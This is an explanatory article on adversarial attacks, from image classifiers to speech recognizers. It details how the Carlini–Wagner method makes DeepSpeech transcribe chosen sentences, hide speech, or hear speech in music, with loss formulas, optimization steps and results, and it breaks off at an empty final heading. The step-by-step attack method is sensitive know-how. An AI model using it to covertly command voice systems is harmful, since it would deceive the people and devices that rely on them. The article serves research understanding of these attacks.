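# Adversarial attacks on speech-to-text and sequence-to-sequence models

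## From image classifiers to speech and text models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, though a person would judge the input nearly unchanged. Research on the problem in neural networks began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Speech recognizers, which turn audio into text, have the same weakness, and so do sequence-to-sequence models, which map one sequence to another, such as a sentence to its translation. Attacking these models is a different task because sound and text are unlike pixels and the output is a whole sentence. The usual starting points are two papers from 2018. Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech recognizer in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, and Cheng and colleagues attacked translation and summarization models in *Seq2Sick*.

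### Attacks on image classifiers

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a label of their own choosing. Write $x$ for the picture, as a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ for the classifier, $t$ for the chosen label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change added to the original. Their problem was then:

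$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+\delta)=t,\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

The condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ is hard to optimize directly because the label changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to $t$. They minimized $c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,t)$ and searched over the constant $c$, which sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified altered versions of randomly chosen photographs all as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

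Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Perturbations of about 0.06, fitted to the network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The ostrich attack was targeted, meaning the model had to produce an output the attacker chose. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. The ostrich attack was also a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, or how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

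Most later attacks fit a general form, which Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, write down for targeted attacks on any input:

$$\text{minimize } \ell(f(x+\delta),t)+\alpha\|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|<\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change, and $\alpha$, which may be zero, sets how strongly larger changes below the cap are penalized. An untargeted attack instead maximizes the loss on the correct answer. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit changes by 0.1, the max norm is 0.1 and the Euclidean norm is 2.8. If only one pixel changes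 by 0.1, both norms are 0.1.

A much cheaper attack followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. This formula is called the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and $t$ replaces $y$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this version alongside the field's standard illustration, a panda that the network labels a gibbon. In that picture $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 left the digits easy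 for people to read but gave error rates of 99.9% on a simple linear-type classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. If a unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then adding $\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The max norm of $\delta$ is $\epsilon$ regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the sum grows with $n$, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one.

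Carlini and Wagner found that one gradient-sign step on audio could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence. At least for targeted attacks, then, a single step does not work better on audio than on small images, although the argument might suggest it would because audio has far more inputs.

One step is crude even on images. Carlini and Wagner had already remarked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method's designers built it for speed and did not aim at the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

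$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. With a max-norm cap, it clips each pixel's total change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. They conceded that there could be isolated perturbations with higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

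### Sound and text as inputs

Digital audio is a sequence of numbers called samples. In Carlini and Wagner's set-up, each sample is a signed 16-bit integer, between −32,768 and 32,767, and each second of audio has 16,000 samples. A three-second recording is therefore a vector of 48,000 numbers, and an attacker can shift each one by a few units. In this respect a sample is much like a pixel, and the formulas above apply unchanged.

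Speech recognizers of that period rarely worked on raw audio samples. They cut the waveform into short frames and computed a summary of each frame's frequency content, called the mel-frequency cepstrum. A white-box attacker who wants to know how a sample affects the transcript has to backpropagate through that computation too.

Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A model reads a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a character, a word, a piece of a word or a control symbol, and an attacker can only replace a token whole or leave it alone. Inside the model, each token corresponds to a vector of real numbers. One can compute a gradient for that vector, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that matches no token in the vocabulary. A cap on the change at each position is therefore of little use, and attackers often count the replaced tokens instead. A single replacement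 can also reverse the meaning of a sentence ("safe" to "unsafe"), in which case a different translation is correct and isn't evidence of a flaw in the model.

### Sentences as outputs

A digit classifier picks one of ten labels and can output a probability for each, while a speech recognizer or translator picks a sequence of tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the number of possible outputs on the order of $V^T$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is the maximum output length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and a sentence of ten tokens, that is $10^{40}$.

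The usual way to handle this is an encoder-decoder model. One network, the encoder, reads the whole input and turns it into vectors. A second network, the decoder, writes the output token by token, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output $Y$ for an input $X$ is the product of those steps, in the notation of *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017):

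$$p(Y\mid X)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid X,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $t$ is the position in the output. There are too many possible outputs $Y$ to check them all for the highest product, so practical systems approximate the search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and stops when the decoder produces an end-of-sentence symbol, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A, so its sentence has probability at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best sentence starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

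Beam search, as described in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), an early neural translation paper by Sutskever and colleagues, keeps a small number $B$ of partial sentences. At each step, it extends each one with every word in the vocabulary and discards all but the $B$ most probable results. A sentence that reaches the end symbol moves to a list of finished candidates. With $B=2$, the search finds the better sentence in the example above. Sutskever and colleagues reported that their system did well even with $B=1$ and that $B=2$ brought most of the gain from beam search. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), beam search has since become the dominant method for translation and summarization.

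Some recognizers, such as DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attacked, don't have a decoder of this kind. DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each character at each frame of audio. It is trained with the CTC loss, which sums over all the frame-by-frame labellings that collapse to a given phrase. Such models can also use greedy or beam decoding.

Both designs affect an attacker in much the same way. The decoder's choices are discrete and give no gradient, so the attacker has to optimize a smooth loss on the output probabilities, then run the decoder to check the result. A strict targeted attack succeeds only if every token matches the target. In an encoder-decoder model, each token also depends on the ones before it, so one early error can cause more errors in the rest of the sentence. This helps untargeted attacks but makes targeted ones harder.

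### Measures of error and loudness

Word error rate is the standard score for a transcript. Count the words that the recognizer substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divide by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If the reference is "turn on the kitchen light" and the transcript is "turn off the light", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion against five reference words, a word error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100%. A recognizer that writes "do not stop it" for "stop" inserts three words against a one-word reference, for a rate of 300%. In attack papers, the reference depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants a high rate measured against what the speaker said, while a targeted attacker wants a low rate measured against the sentence they chose.

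Translations call for a different score, since a good one can differ from the reference in many words. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap of word sequences. For each length $n$ from one to four words, let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. In its usual form BLEU is

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is a penalty below 1 for outputs shorter than the reference. Many authors multiply by 100. The score of 34.81 that *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives for the Sutskever system is 0.3481 on the scale used here. BLEU registers wording only, and the loss of a "not" in a long sentence costs little.

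Two measures describe how loud an audio perturbation is, both in decibels. The relative peak level, which Carlini and Wagner use, compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the original:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is one tenth of the original's, and at −40 dB one hundredth. More negative is quieter. The signal-to-noise ratio compares energy over the whole recording, and there a higher number means quieter noise:

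$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Converting between relative peak level and signal-to-noise ratio requires the waveforms. For a one-second signal sampled at 16 kHz whose samples all have magnitude 1, a perturbation of magnitude 0.1 on every sample has a relative peak level of −20 dB and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. A one-sample click of magnitude 0.1 has the same relative peak level, but its signal-to-noise ratio is about 62 dB. Neither number measures whether a person would hear the change.

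### Attacks on speech before the Carlini–Wagner attack

By the start of 2018, researchers had also attacked malware detectors and game-playing agents. They had done less work on speech, and each of the main results lacked something the image attacks had.

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) made sounds that a speech recognizer interprets as a command but people hear as noise. Their white-box attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer that uses older statistical methods rather than a neural network. Sphinx recognized one such command in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. Paid volunteers wrote 377 transcripts of these sounds, and the researchers judged that the listener had understood the command in one of them. Listeners understood ordinary spoken commands 74% of the time.

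The black-box version, played to phones running Google's recognizer, was weaker. With background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB (commands at 88 dB, noise at 73 dB), the phones accepted 60% of the obfuscated commands and 85% of the normal ones. Listeners understood 41% of the obfuscated commands, and they understood "call 911" more often when it was obfuscated than when it was normal. In both versions, the attackers tried to make speech unintelligible to people. They did not have to keep a harmless recording sounding the same, so these sounds are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above.

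Houdini did start from real recordings. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, wanted to raise the word error rate itself, which is a count and has no useful gradient. They multiplied it by a smooth factor:

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

Here $g$ is the score the network gives a transcript, $y$ the correct transcript, $\hat y$ the predicted one, $\gamma$ a random draw from a standard normal distribution and $\ell$ the word error rate. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, which supplies the gradient, and the product approaches the true error rate as the network becomes more confident in the wrong transcript. On 2,620 clips of read English, at the smallest distortion tested, attacks using this loss produced 2.3 times the word error rate of attacks using the CTC loss. In a listening test on 100 altered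 clips, people distinguished altered from original 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cisse and colleagues do not state the distortion level of those clips. They also played a few altered clips to a phone running Google Voice, whose model they had no access to, and its transcripts became much worse.

Those attacks were all untargeted. When Cisse and colleagues tried to make the model output a chosen sentence, they came close only if it sounded like the original, and even then the match was loose. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

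Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, reached arbitrary targets, but on an easier problem. The model they attacked was a classifier that sorted one-second clips into a short, fixed list of labels, mostly single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". They aimed each of 500 clips at the nine other words and succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. The attack was black-box, although the attacker could see the model's probability for each label. A genetic algorithm made random changes to a clip, then kept and recombined the ones that raised the target word's score. It altered only the eight least significant bits of some audio samples, so each change was under 1% of the 16-bit range. In 1,500 judgements, 23 listeners chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's target 0.6% of the time.

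Alzantot and colleagues avoided gradients because they believed nobody could compute them efficiently through the cepstrum step, although Carlini and colleagues had differentiated through it two years earlier to build their hidden commands. Alzantot and colleagues left open whether anyone could impose whole sentences on a larger recognizer.

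## The Carlini–Wagner attack on speech-to-text

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can make a speech recognizer transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker chooses, by adding a perturbation much quieter than the recording. Cisse and colleagues had earlier concluded that such attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images, after their own targeted attempts largely failed. The 2018 attack was white-box, and Carlini and Wagner fed the altered file directly to the recognizer, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They attacked only DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer from Mozilla.

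### How DeepSpeech turns sound into characters

DeepSpeech follows a published design by researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. According to Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017), the first release had over 120 million parameters, and the team trained it on about 3,000 hours of speech. Mozilla has since discontinued the project.

A preprocessing step computes the mel-frequency cepstrum for 50 frames per second of audio, so a three-second clip becomes 150 frames. Each frame begins 320 samples after the previous one.

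The frames then pass through five layers. The first three are fully connected, and the first of them takes each frame together with its neighbours as input. Mozilla's *DeepSpeech Model*, the documentation of a later version, puts this context at nine frames on each side, or about 0.38 seconds in all. The fourth layer is recurrent, so it carries information from frame to frame. In the 2017 release it ran through the clip in both directions, so the output at any frame could depend on the whole recording. The fifth layer is fully connected, and the network then outputs a probability for each symbol at each frame. The 29 symbols are the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a special "blank". For the three-second clip, the output is a grid of 150 × 29 = 4,350 probabilities.

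Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) addresses two problems in producing a transcript from this grid. Most letters take several frames to pronounce, and the training data contains only recordings and their transcripts, with no record of which frame belongs to which letter.

### The CTC loss

An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame. CTC turns an alignment into a phrase by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's keep them from merging into one. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the example of "hello", which would become "helo" without a blank between its two l's.

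The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one per frame. Many alignments give the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them. If $y^i_k$ is the probability of symbol $k$ at frame $i$, the loss for a target phrase $t$ is

$$\text{CTC}(x,t)=-\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\;\prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over every alignment $\pi$ that collapses to $t$. Take a clip of just two frames, and suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank a probability of 0.6 in both.

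| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (empty) |
| a | blank | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| blank | a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| a | a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |

The most probable single alignment is two blanks, which gives the empty phrase. But the probabilities of the three alignments for "a" add up to 0.64, so "a" is the more probable phrase. Its CTC loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.446.

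Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each frame and collapses the result, so here it outputs nothing, while a decoder that adds up alignments outputs "a". The textbook *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* describes this failure and notes that it can occur when the network predicts a label weakly over several consecutive frames. Its author knew of no general, tractable way to find the most probable phrase exactly. In practice, people use a form of beam search that adds up the alignments leading to each candidate phrase. Mozilla also scored the candidates with a language model, which estimates how plausible a word sequence is in English. This lowered the word error rate on a standard test set from 16% to 6.5%.

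Enumerating the alignments is hopeless for real clips. For 100 frames (two seconds of audio at DeepSpeech's rate) and a phrase of 50 characters without repeats, Hannun puts their number at about $10^{40}$. The loss is still cheap to compute, because alignments that have reached the same point in the phrase at the same frame can share one running total. Write the phrase with blanks around every character, as $z=(\text{blank},t_1,\text{blank},t_2,\dots,\text{blank})$, and let $A_i(s)$ be the total probability of having reached position $s$ at frame $i$. Then

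$$A_i(s)=\big(A_{i-1}(s)+A_{i-1}(s-1)+A_{i-1}(s-2)\big)\,y^i_{z_s}$$

except that the third term drops out when $z_s$ is a blank or repeats the character at $z_{s-2}$. In the two-frame example, $z$ is (blank, a, blank). After frame 1 the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After frame 2 they are 0.36, (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.40, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A complete alignment may end on the last character or on the final blank, so the phrase has probability 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64, as before. The 50-character phrase needs about 10,000 such totals.

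The gradient of the loss is just as easy to compute. With respect to the network's raw score for symbol $k$ at frame $i$, before scores are converted into probabilities, it equals $y^i_k$ minus the share of the target's total probability that comes from alignments with $k at that frame. In the example, the alignments for "a" that have an "a" in frame 1 contribute 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 of the total 0.64, a share of 0.625. The gradient for that score is 0.4 − 0.625 = −0.225, so a step that lowers the loss raises the score of "a". For the blank's score in the same frame, the gradient is +0.225. Training uses these gradients to update the network's parameters, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and backpropagates the gradients to the audio.

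### The optimization, in order

What Carlini and Wagner wanted was the quietest perturbation that changes the transcript:

$$\text{minimize } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{subject to } C(x+\delta)=t,\; x+\delta\in[-M,M]$$

Here $C$ is the recognizer including its decoder, $\text{dB}_x$ is the relative peak level, and $M = 2^{15}$ is the largest value a sample can hold. As with the ostrich attack, the condition on the output provides no useful gradient, so a smooth loss has to replace it. The ideal loss would be zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. Such a loss is easy to construct for an image classifier, which outputs a probability for each label, but harder for DeepSpeech, whose transcript depends on a separate decoding step.

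If the CTC loss reaches zero, the target phrase has probability 1 and the attack has succeeded, but the attack can also succeed while the loss is positive. In the two-frame clip, an attacker who wants "a" succeeds against a decoder that adds up alignments at a loss of 0.446, and one who wants silence succeeds against a greedy decoder at a loss of −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. On real recordings, attacks can succeed at much higher losses. In one case that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript matched the target once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the target phrase, which can still be the most probable phrase because the network spreads the remaining probability over a vast number of others. An optimizer that keeps lowering the CTC loss after the transcript matches the target may therefore change the audio more than it needs to.

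The other difficulty was the loudness measure. The relative peak level depends only on the largest sample of $\delta$. Pushing that sample down leaves another one as the largest, and an optimizer that works on the peak directly tends to oscillate instead of settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore moved the peak into a cap and minimized the squared size of the perturbation below it:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,t) \quad \text{subject to } \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

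The constant $c$ weighs the transcript against the size of the change. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Set the cap $\tau$ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression for every sample of the clip at once, back from the CTC loss through the network and the cepstrum step to the waveform.
3. Take a step with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, and repeat for up to 5,000 iterations.
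4. When the recognizer outputs the target, lower $\tau$ and continue from the current $\delta$. Stop when no solution turns up under the new cap.

For a clip whose loudest sample is 10,000, a cap of −31 dB limits the change in each sample to about 282. Carlini and Wagner set Adam's learning rate to 10, so each step typically changes a sample by at most about 10 units.

The earlier white-box attack in *Hidden Voice Commands* built its sounds one frame at a time. DeepSpeech's recurrent layer links distant frames, so it makes sense to optimize the whole clip at once.

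In a talk on the work, Carlini and Wagner said the only change really necessary was to replace an image loss with the CTC loss, though they acknowledged some further details. One was that audio files store integers while the optimizer works with real numbers, so rounding could destroy the effect. They added random noise during optimization so that the result did not depend on such fine adjustments.

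Because the cap keeps falling, a run usually produces several successful perturbations before the quietest one. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which applies the attack to a later release of DeepSpeech, therefore records the iterations of the first and best successes separately.

### Results on Common Voice

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers. For each clip, they randomly chose ten incorrect target transcripts that were short enough for the length of the clip. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

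All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The perturbation's peak level relative to the original clip averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. In a clip that peaks at 10,000, the mean corresponds to a largest change of 282, and the ends of the interval to 1,778 and 56. An attacker could therefore rely on producing the chosen sentence but not on keeping the perturbation quiet, since its peak varied by a factor of about 32 across the interval.

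One attack took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080Ti graphics card. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to a few minutes per example by running ten attacks at once and then fine-tuning each one.

Longer targets were harder to produce. Each additional character raised the peak of the perturbation by about 0.1 dB, so 40 extra characters would multiply it by about 1.6. Longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel, though the data did not establish this with statistical confidence. In one example from the talk, Carlini and Wagner took a recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", which has 50 characters, and made DeepSpeech transcribe it as the first lines of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which have more than 160.

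Carlini and Wagner describe the perturbation as nearly inaudible and compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They ran no listening test but invited readers to listen for themselves. On their project page, they call the difference between a clip that says "without the dataset the article is useless" and its altered version "subtle", and suggest listening closely to hear it. They also claim that the altered audio is over 99.9% similar to the original, without defining the percentage. A level of −31 dB is 2.8% of the original's peak amplitude and 0.08% of its peak power, so the claim holds if similarity is measured by power but not if it is measured by amplitude.

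### A loss that stops pushing

Minimizing the CTC loss uses some of the perturbation on changes that don't affect the transcript. Suppose the target is "abcd" and the recognizer already outputs "abcx". Only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also falls when "a" becomes more certain. If the correct symbol has probability 0.55 at some frame, it is already the most likely symbol there. Raising its probability to 0.9 requires altering the audio more and doesn't change a greedy transcript, but if one alignment already dominates, it lowers that frame's contribution to the loss from 0.60 to 0.11.

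In their earlier work on images, Carlini and Wagner had found that the choice of loss can change the size of a perturbation by a factor of three or more. For audio, Carlini and Wagner adapted a loss that becomes zero as soon as the desired symbol leads:

$$\ell(y,k)=\max\Big(\max_{k'\neq k} y_{k'}-y_k,\;0\Big)$$

The formula printed in their paper reverses the two terms inside the outer maximum, so the loss would be zero when a wrong symbol is the most probable and would grow as the desired symbol's lead increased. Their text describes the opposite, and the form given here follows the text. If the desired symbol has probability 0.2 and the most probable symbol has 0.5, the loss is 0.3. If the desired symbol is the most probable, at 0.55, the loss is zero, and the optimizer can work on reducing the loss at other positions.

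This loss needs to know which symbol belongs at each frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner proceeded in two steps. They first ran the attack with the CTC loss and read off the most probable symbol at each frame of the result. Then they fixed that alignment $\pi$ and started again from the perturbation they had, this time solving

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^i,\pi_i\big) \quad \text{subject to } \text{dB}_x(\delta)<\tau$$

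where $f(x+\delta)^i$ is the set of symbol probabilities at frame $i$. Each frame has its own weight $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce than others. With a single weight for the whole phrase, the value has to be high enough for the most stubborn character, and the optimizer then pays too little attention to quietness everywhere else.

On the same 100 clips, the mean level fell from −31 to −38 dB. In a clip that peaks at 10,000, the largest change drops from 282 to about 126.

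The quieter examples are only guaranteed to work against greedy decoding. In the two-frame clip, if the attacker wants the empty phrase and has fixed the alignment "blank, blank", the blank already leads at both frames with 0.6, so the loss is zero and the optimizer makes no further change. A greedy decoder then outputs nothing, but a decoder that adds up the probabilities of each phrase's alignments outputs "a". Against beam search, Carlini and Wagner found that the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original, but not an exact match. This limits the attack, since Mozilla's recognizer owed much of its accuracy to beam search with a language model. The −38 dB figure describes a weaker form of the recognizer than the one Mozilla recommended for its accuracy, and −31 dB is the better measure of the attack in general.

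### Dense text, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, which limits transcripts to 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached this limit with a mean perturbation level of −18 dB. At this density every frame must hold its own character, so only one alignment exists and the attacker doesn't have to search for it. Only text without double letters can reach the limit, because CTC needs an extra frame for a blank between two identical letters.

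Carlini and Wagner also attacked recordings without any speech. With five-second clips of classical music as input and sentences from Common Voice as targets, they needed 20,000 iterations and a mean distortion of −20 dB. They call this distortion "slightly larger" than for speech, but going from −31 to −20 dB multiplies its peak amplitude by about 3.5. One clip on the project page is four seconds of a Bach cello suite, altered so that DeepSpeech transcribes it as "speech can be embedded in music".

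The reverse is to hide speech so that the recognizer outputs nothing. An attacker can simply use the empty phrase as the target. Carlini and Wagner did slightly better by accepting any mix of blanks and spaces as silence:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_i \max\Big(\max_{k\notin S} f(x)^i_k-\max_{k\in S} f(x)^i_k,\;0\Big),\qquad S=\{\text{blank},\text{space}\}$$

The printed formula has the same reversed sign, which is corrected here. Carlini and Wagner could turn any phrase into silence with perturbations below −45 dB.

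| Attack | Relative peak level | Largest change in a clip that peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB (mean) | 282 |
| Any sentence, fixed alignment, greedy decoding only | −38 dB (mean) | 126 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB (mean) | 1,259 |
| Music heard as speech | −20 dB (mean) | 1,000 |
| Speech heard as silence | below −45 dB | below 56 |

By these numbers, removing characters is much easier than creating them. *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* explains that CTC networks typically output blanks most of the time, with short spikes where they recognize a label. This probably contributes to the difference, since an attacker who wants silence only has to suppress the spikes. Carlini and Wagner used the result to explain part of the effect of clip length. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and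 keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. A short recording has fewer sounds to choose from, so the perturbation has to create the missing characters.

### Why one gradient step fails

If DeepSpeech were as linear as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed image networks to be, the gradient at the original recording would remain approximately correct some distance away. The loss for the target phrase would then fall throughout a single step based on the gradient's sign.

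To test this, Carlini and Wagner took a recording for which they already had a successful perturbation. They measured the CTC loss for the target along a straight line from the original to the adversarial example, then over the same distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. Close to the original, the loss fell faster in the gradient-sign direction, but it soon levelled off well above the point at which the transcript matches the target. Along the line to the adversarial example, the loss kept falling until it reached that point. The plot extends to a Euclidean distance of about 3,000. Over a three-second clip that is a typical change of about 14 units per sample, so the gradient at the starting point becomes inaccurate within quite a small region.

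Carlini and Wagner blame the strong non-linearity of the cepstrum computation and of the recurrent layer's many rounds. They conclude that linearity does not hold for audio and offer this as preliminary evidence that adversarial examples have different properties on audio than on images.

The single step clearly fails, but it is less clear why. The plot shows only one recording, and audio isn't the only difference between the two settings, since the attacker here also demands a whole sentence rather than one label. A single step has to get dozens of characters right at once, and a change that helps one may well spoil another. One way to check would be to try a single targeted step on a spoken-word classifier with the same cepstrum computation, where the input is audio but the output is one label. The gradient-sign method did work on DeepSpeech for untargeted attacks, although iterative optimization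 needed less distortion. In their talk, Carlini and Wagner instead emphasized as their key finding that most results on images carry over to audio without much modification.

### What the attack does to a speaker's voice

Researchers continued to test attacks on DeepSpeech for years. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the same combination of squared perturbation and CTC loss, and examined whether a side effect of the attack was to stop a speaker verification system from matching the altered clip to the original speaker. Such a system turns a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts two recordings as the same speaker if their embeddings are similar enough.

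They took one clip from each of 109 English speakers and tried to push it to 16 target phrases, from "yes" to long sentences packed with rare letters. They then compared each original with its altered version (a same-speaker pair) and with the altered clips of all other speakers (different-speaker pairs). The acceptance threshold let through 0.1% of the different-speaker pairs. A second measure, $d'$, expresses how far apart the two groups of similarity scores lie:

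$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{same}}-\mu_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{same}}+\sigma^2_{\text{diff}})}}$$

with $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the scores in each group. The table gives some of the results for ECAPA-TDNN, one of two verification models they tried. The character counts include spaces.

| Target phrase | Characters | Speakers | Same-speaker pairs accepted | $d'$ |
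|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 3 | 109 | 100% | 9.68 |
| "open the door" | 13 | 109 | 100% | 9.11 |
| "do go big bag dig" | 17 | 109 | 100% | 8.44 |
| "call emergency services" | 23 | 109 | 97% | 5.59 |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 26 | 109 | 99% | 7.46 |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 44 | 109 | 91% | 4.80 |
| Long sentence about a wizard and a frog | 108 | 81 | 44% | 3.07 |
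| Long sentence about "quantum driven flux engines" | 123 | 47 | 68% | 3.10 |

An attack on the transcript can thus also weaken the match to the speaker, and long targets weaken it severely. The other verification model, a ResNet, showed the same trend but accepted more of the pairs for the sentence about the wizard, at 72%.

Dar and colleagues attribute much of this to phonetics. They report that targets full of fricatives (sounds like "s" and "sh") and affricates (like "ch") were disproportionately unstable, whereas phrases rich in vowels held up. Their figures don't separate that effect from the effects of length and loudness. Ranking the phrases in the table by length puts them almost in order of $d'$. The main exception is "call emergency services", which did worse than the slightly longer "shhh she sees the sea fish", and both are rich in fricatives. Verification also got worse as the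 perturbations got louder, from a signal-to-noise ratio of around 40 dB down to 15 dB, and Carlini and Wagner had found that longer targets need louder perturbations. The study doesn't include a comparison with random noise at the same levels, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from noise alone.

The number of speakers falls in the last two rows. The study gives no reason, but clip length is a likely one. At 50 frames per second, the 123-character sentence, with its two double letters, needs at least 2.5 seconds of audio, so it cannot fit in a shorter clip. Carlini and Wagner excluded such impossible targets in advance, so the smaller numbers don't necessarily contradict their 100% success rate.

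### The questions the attack left open

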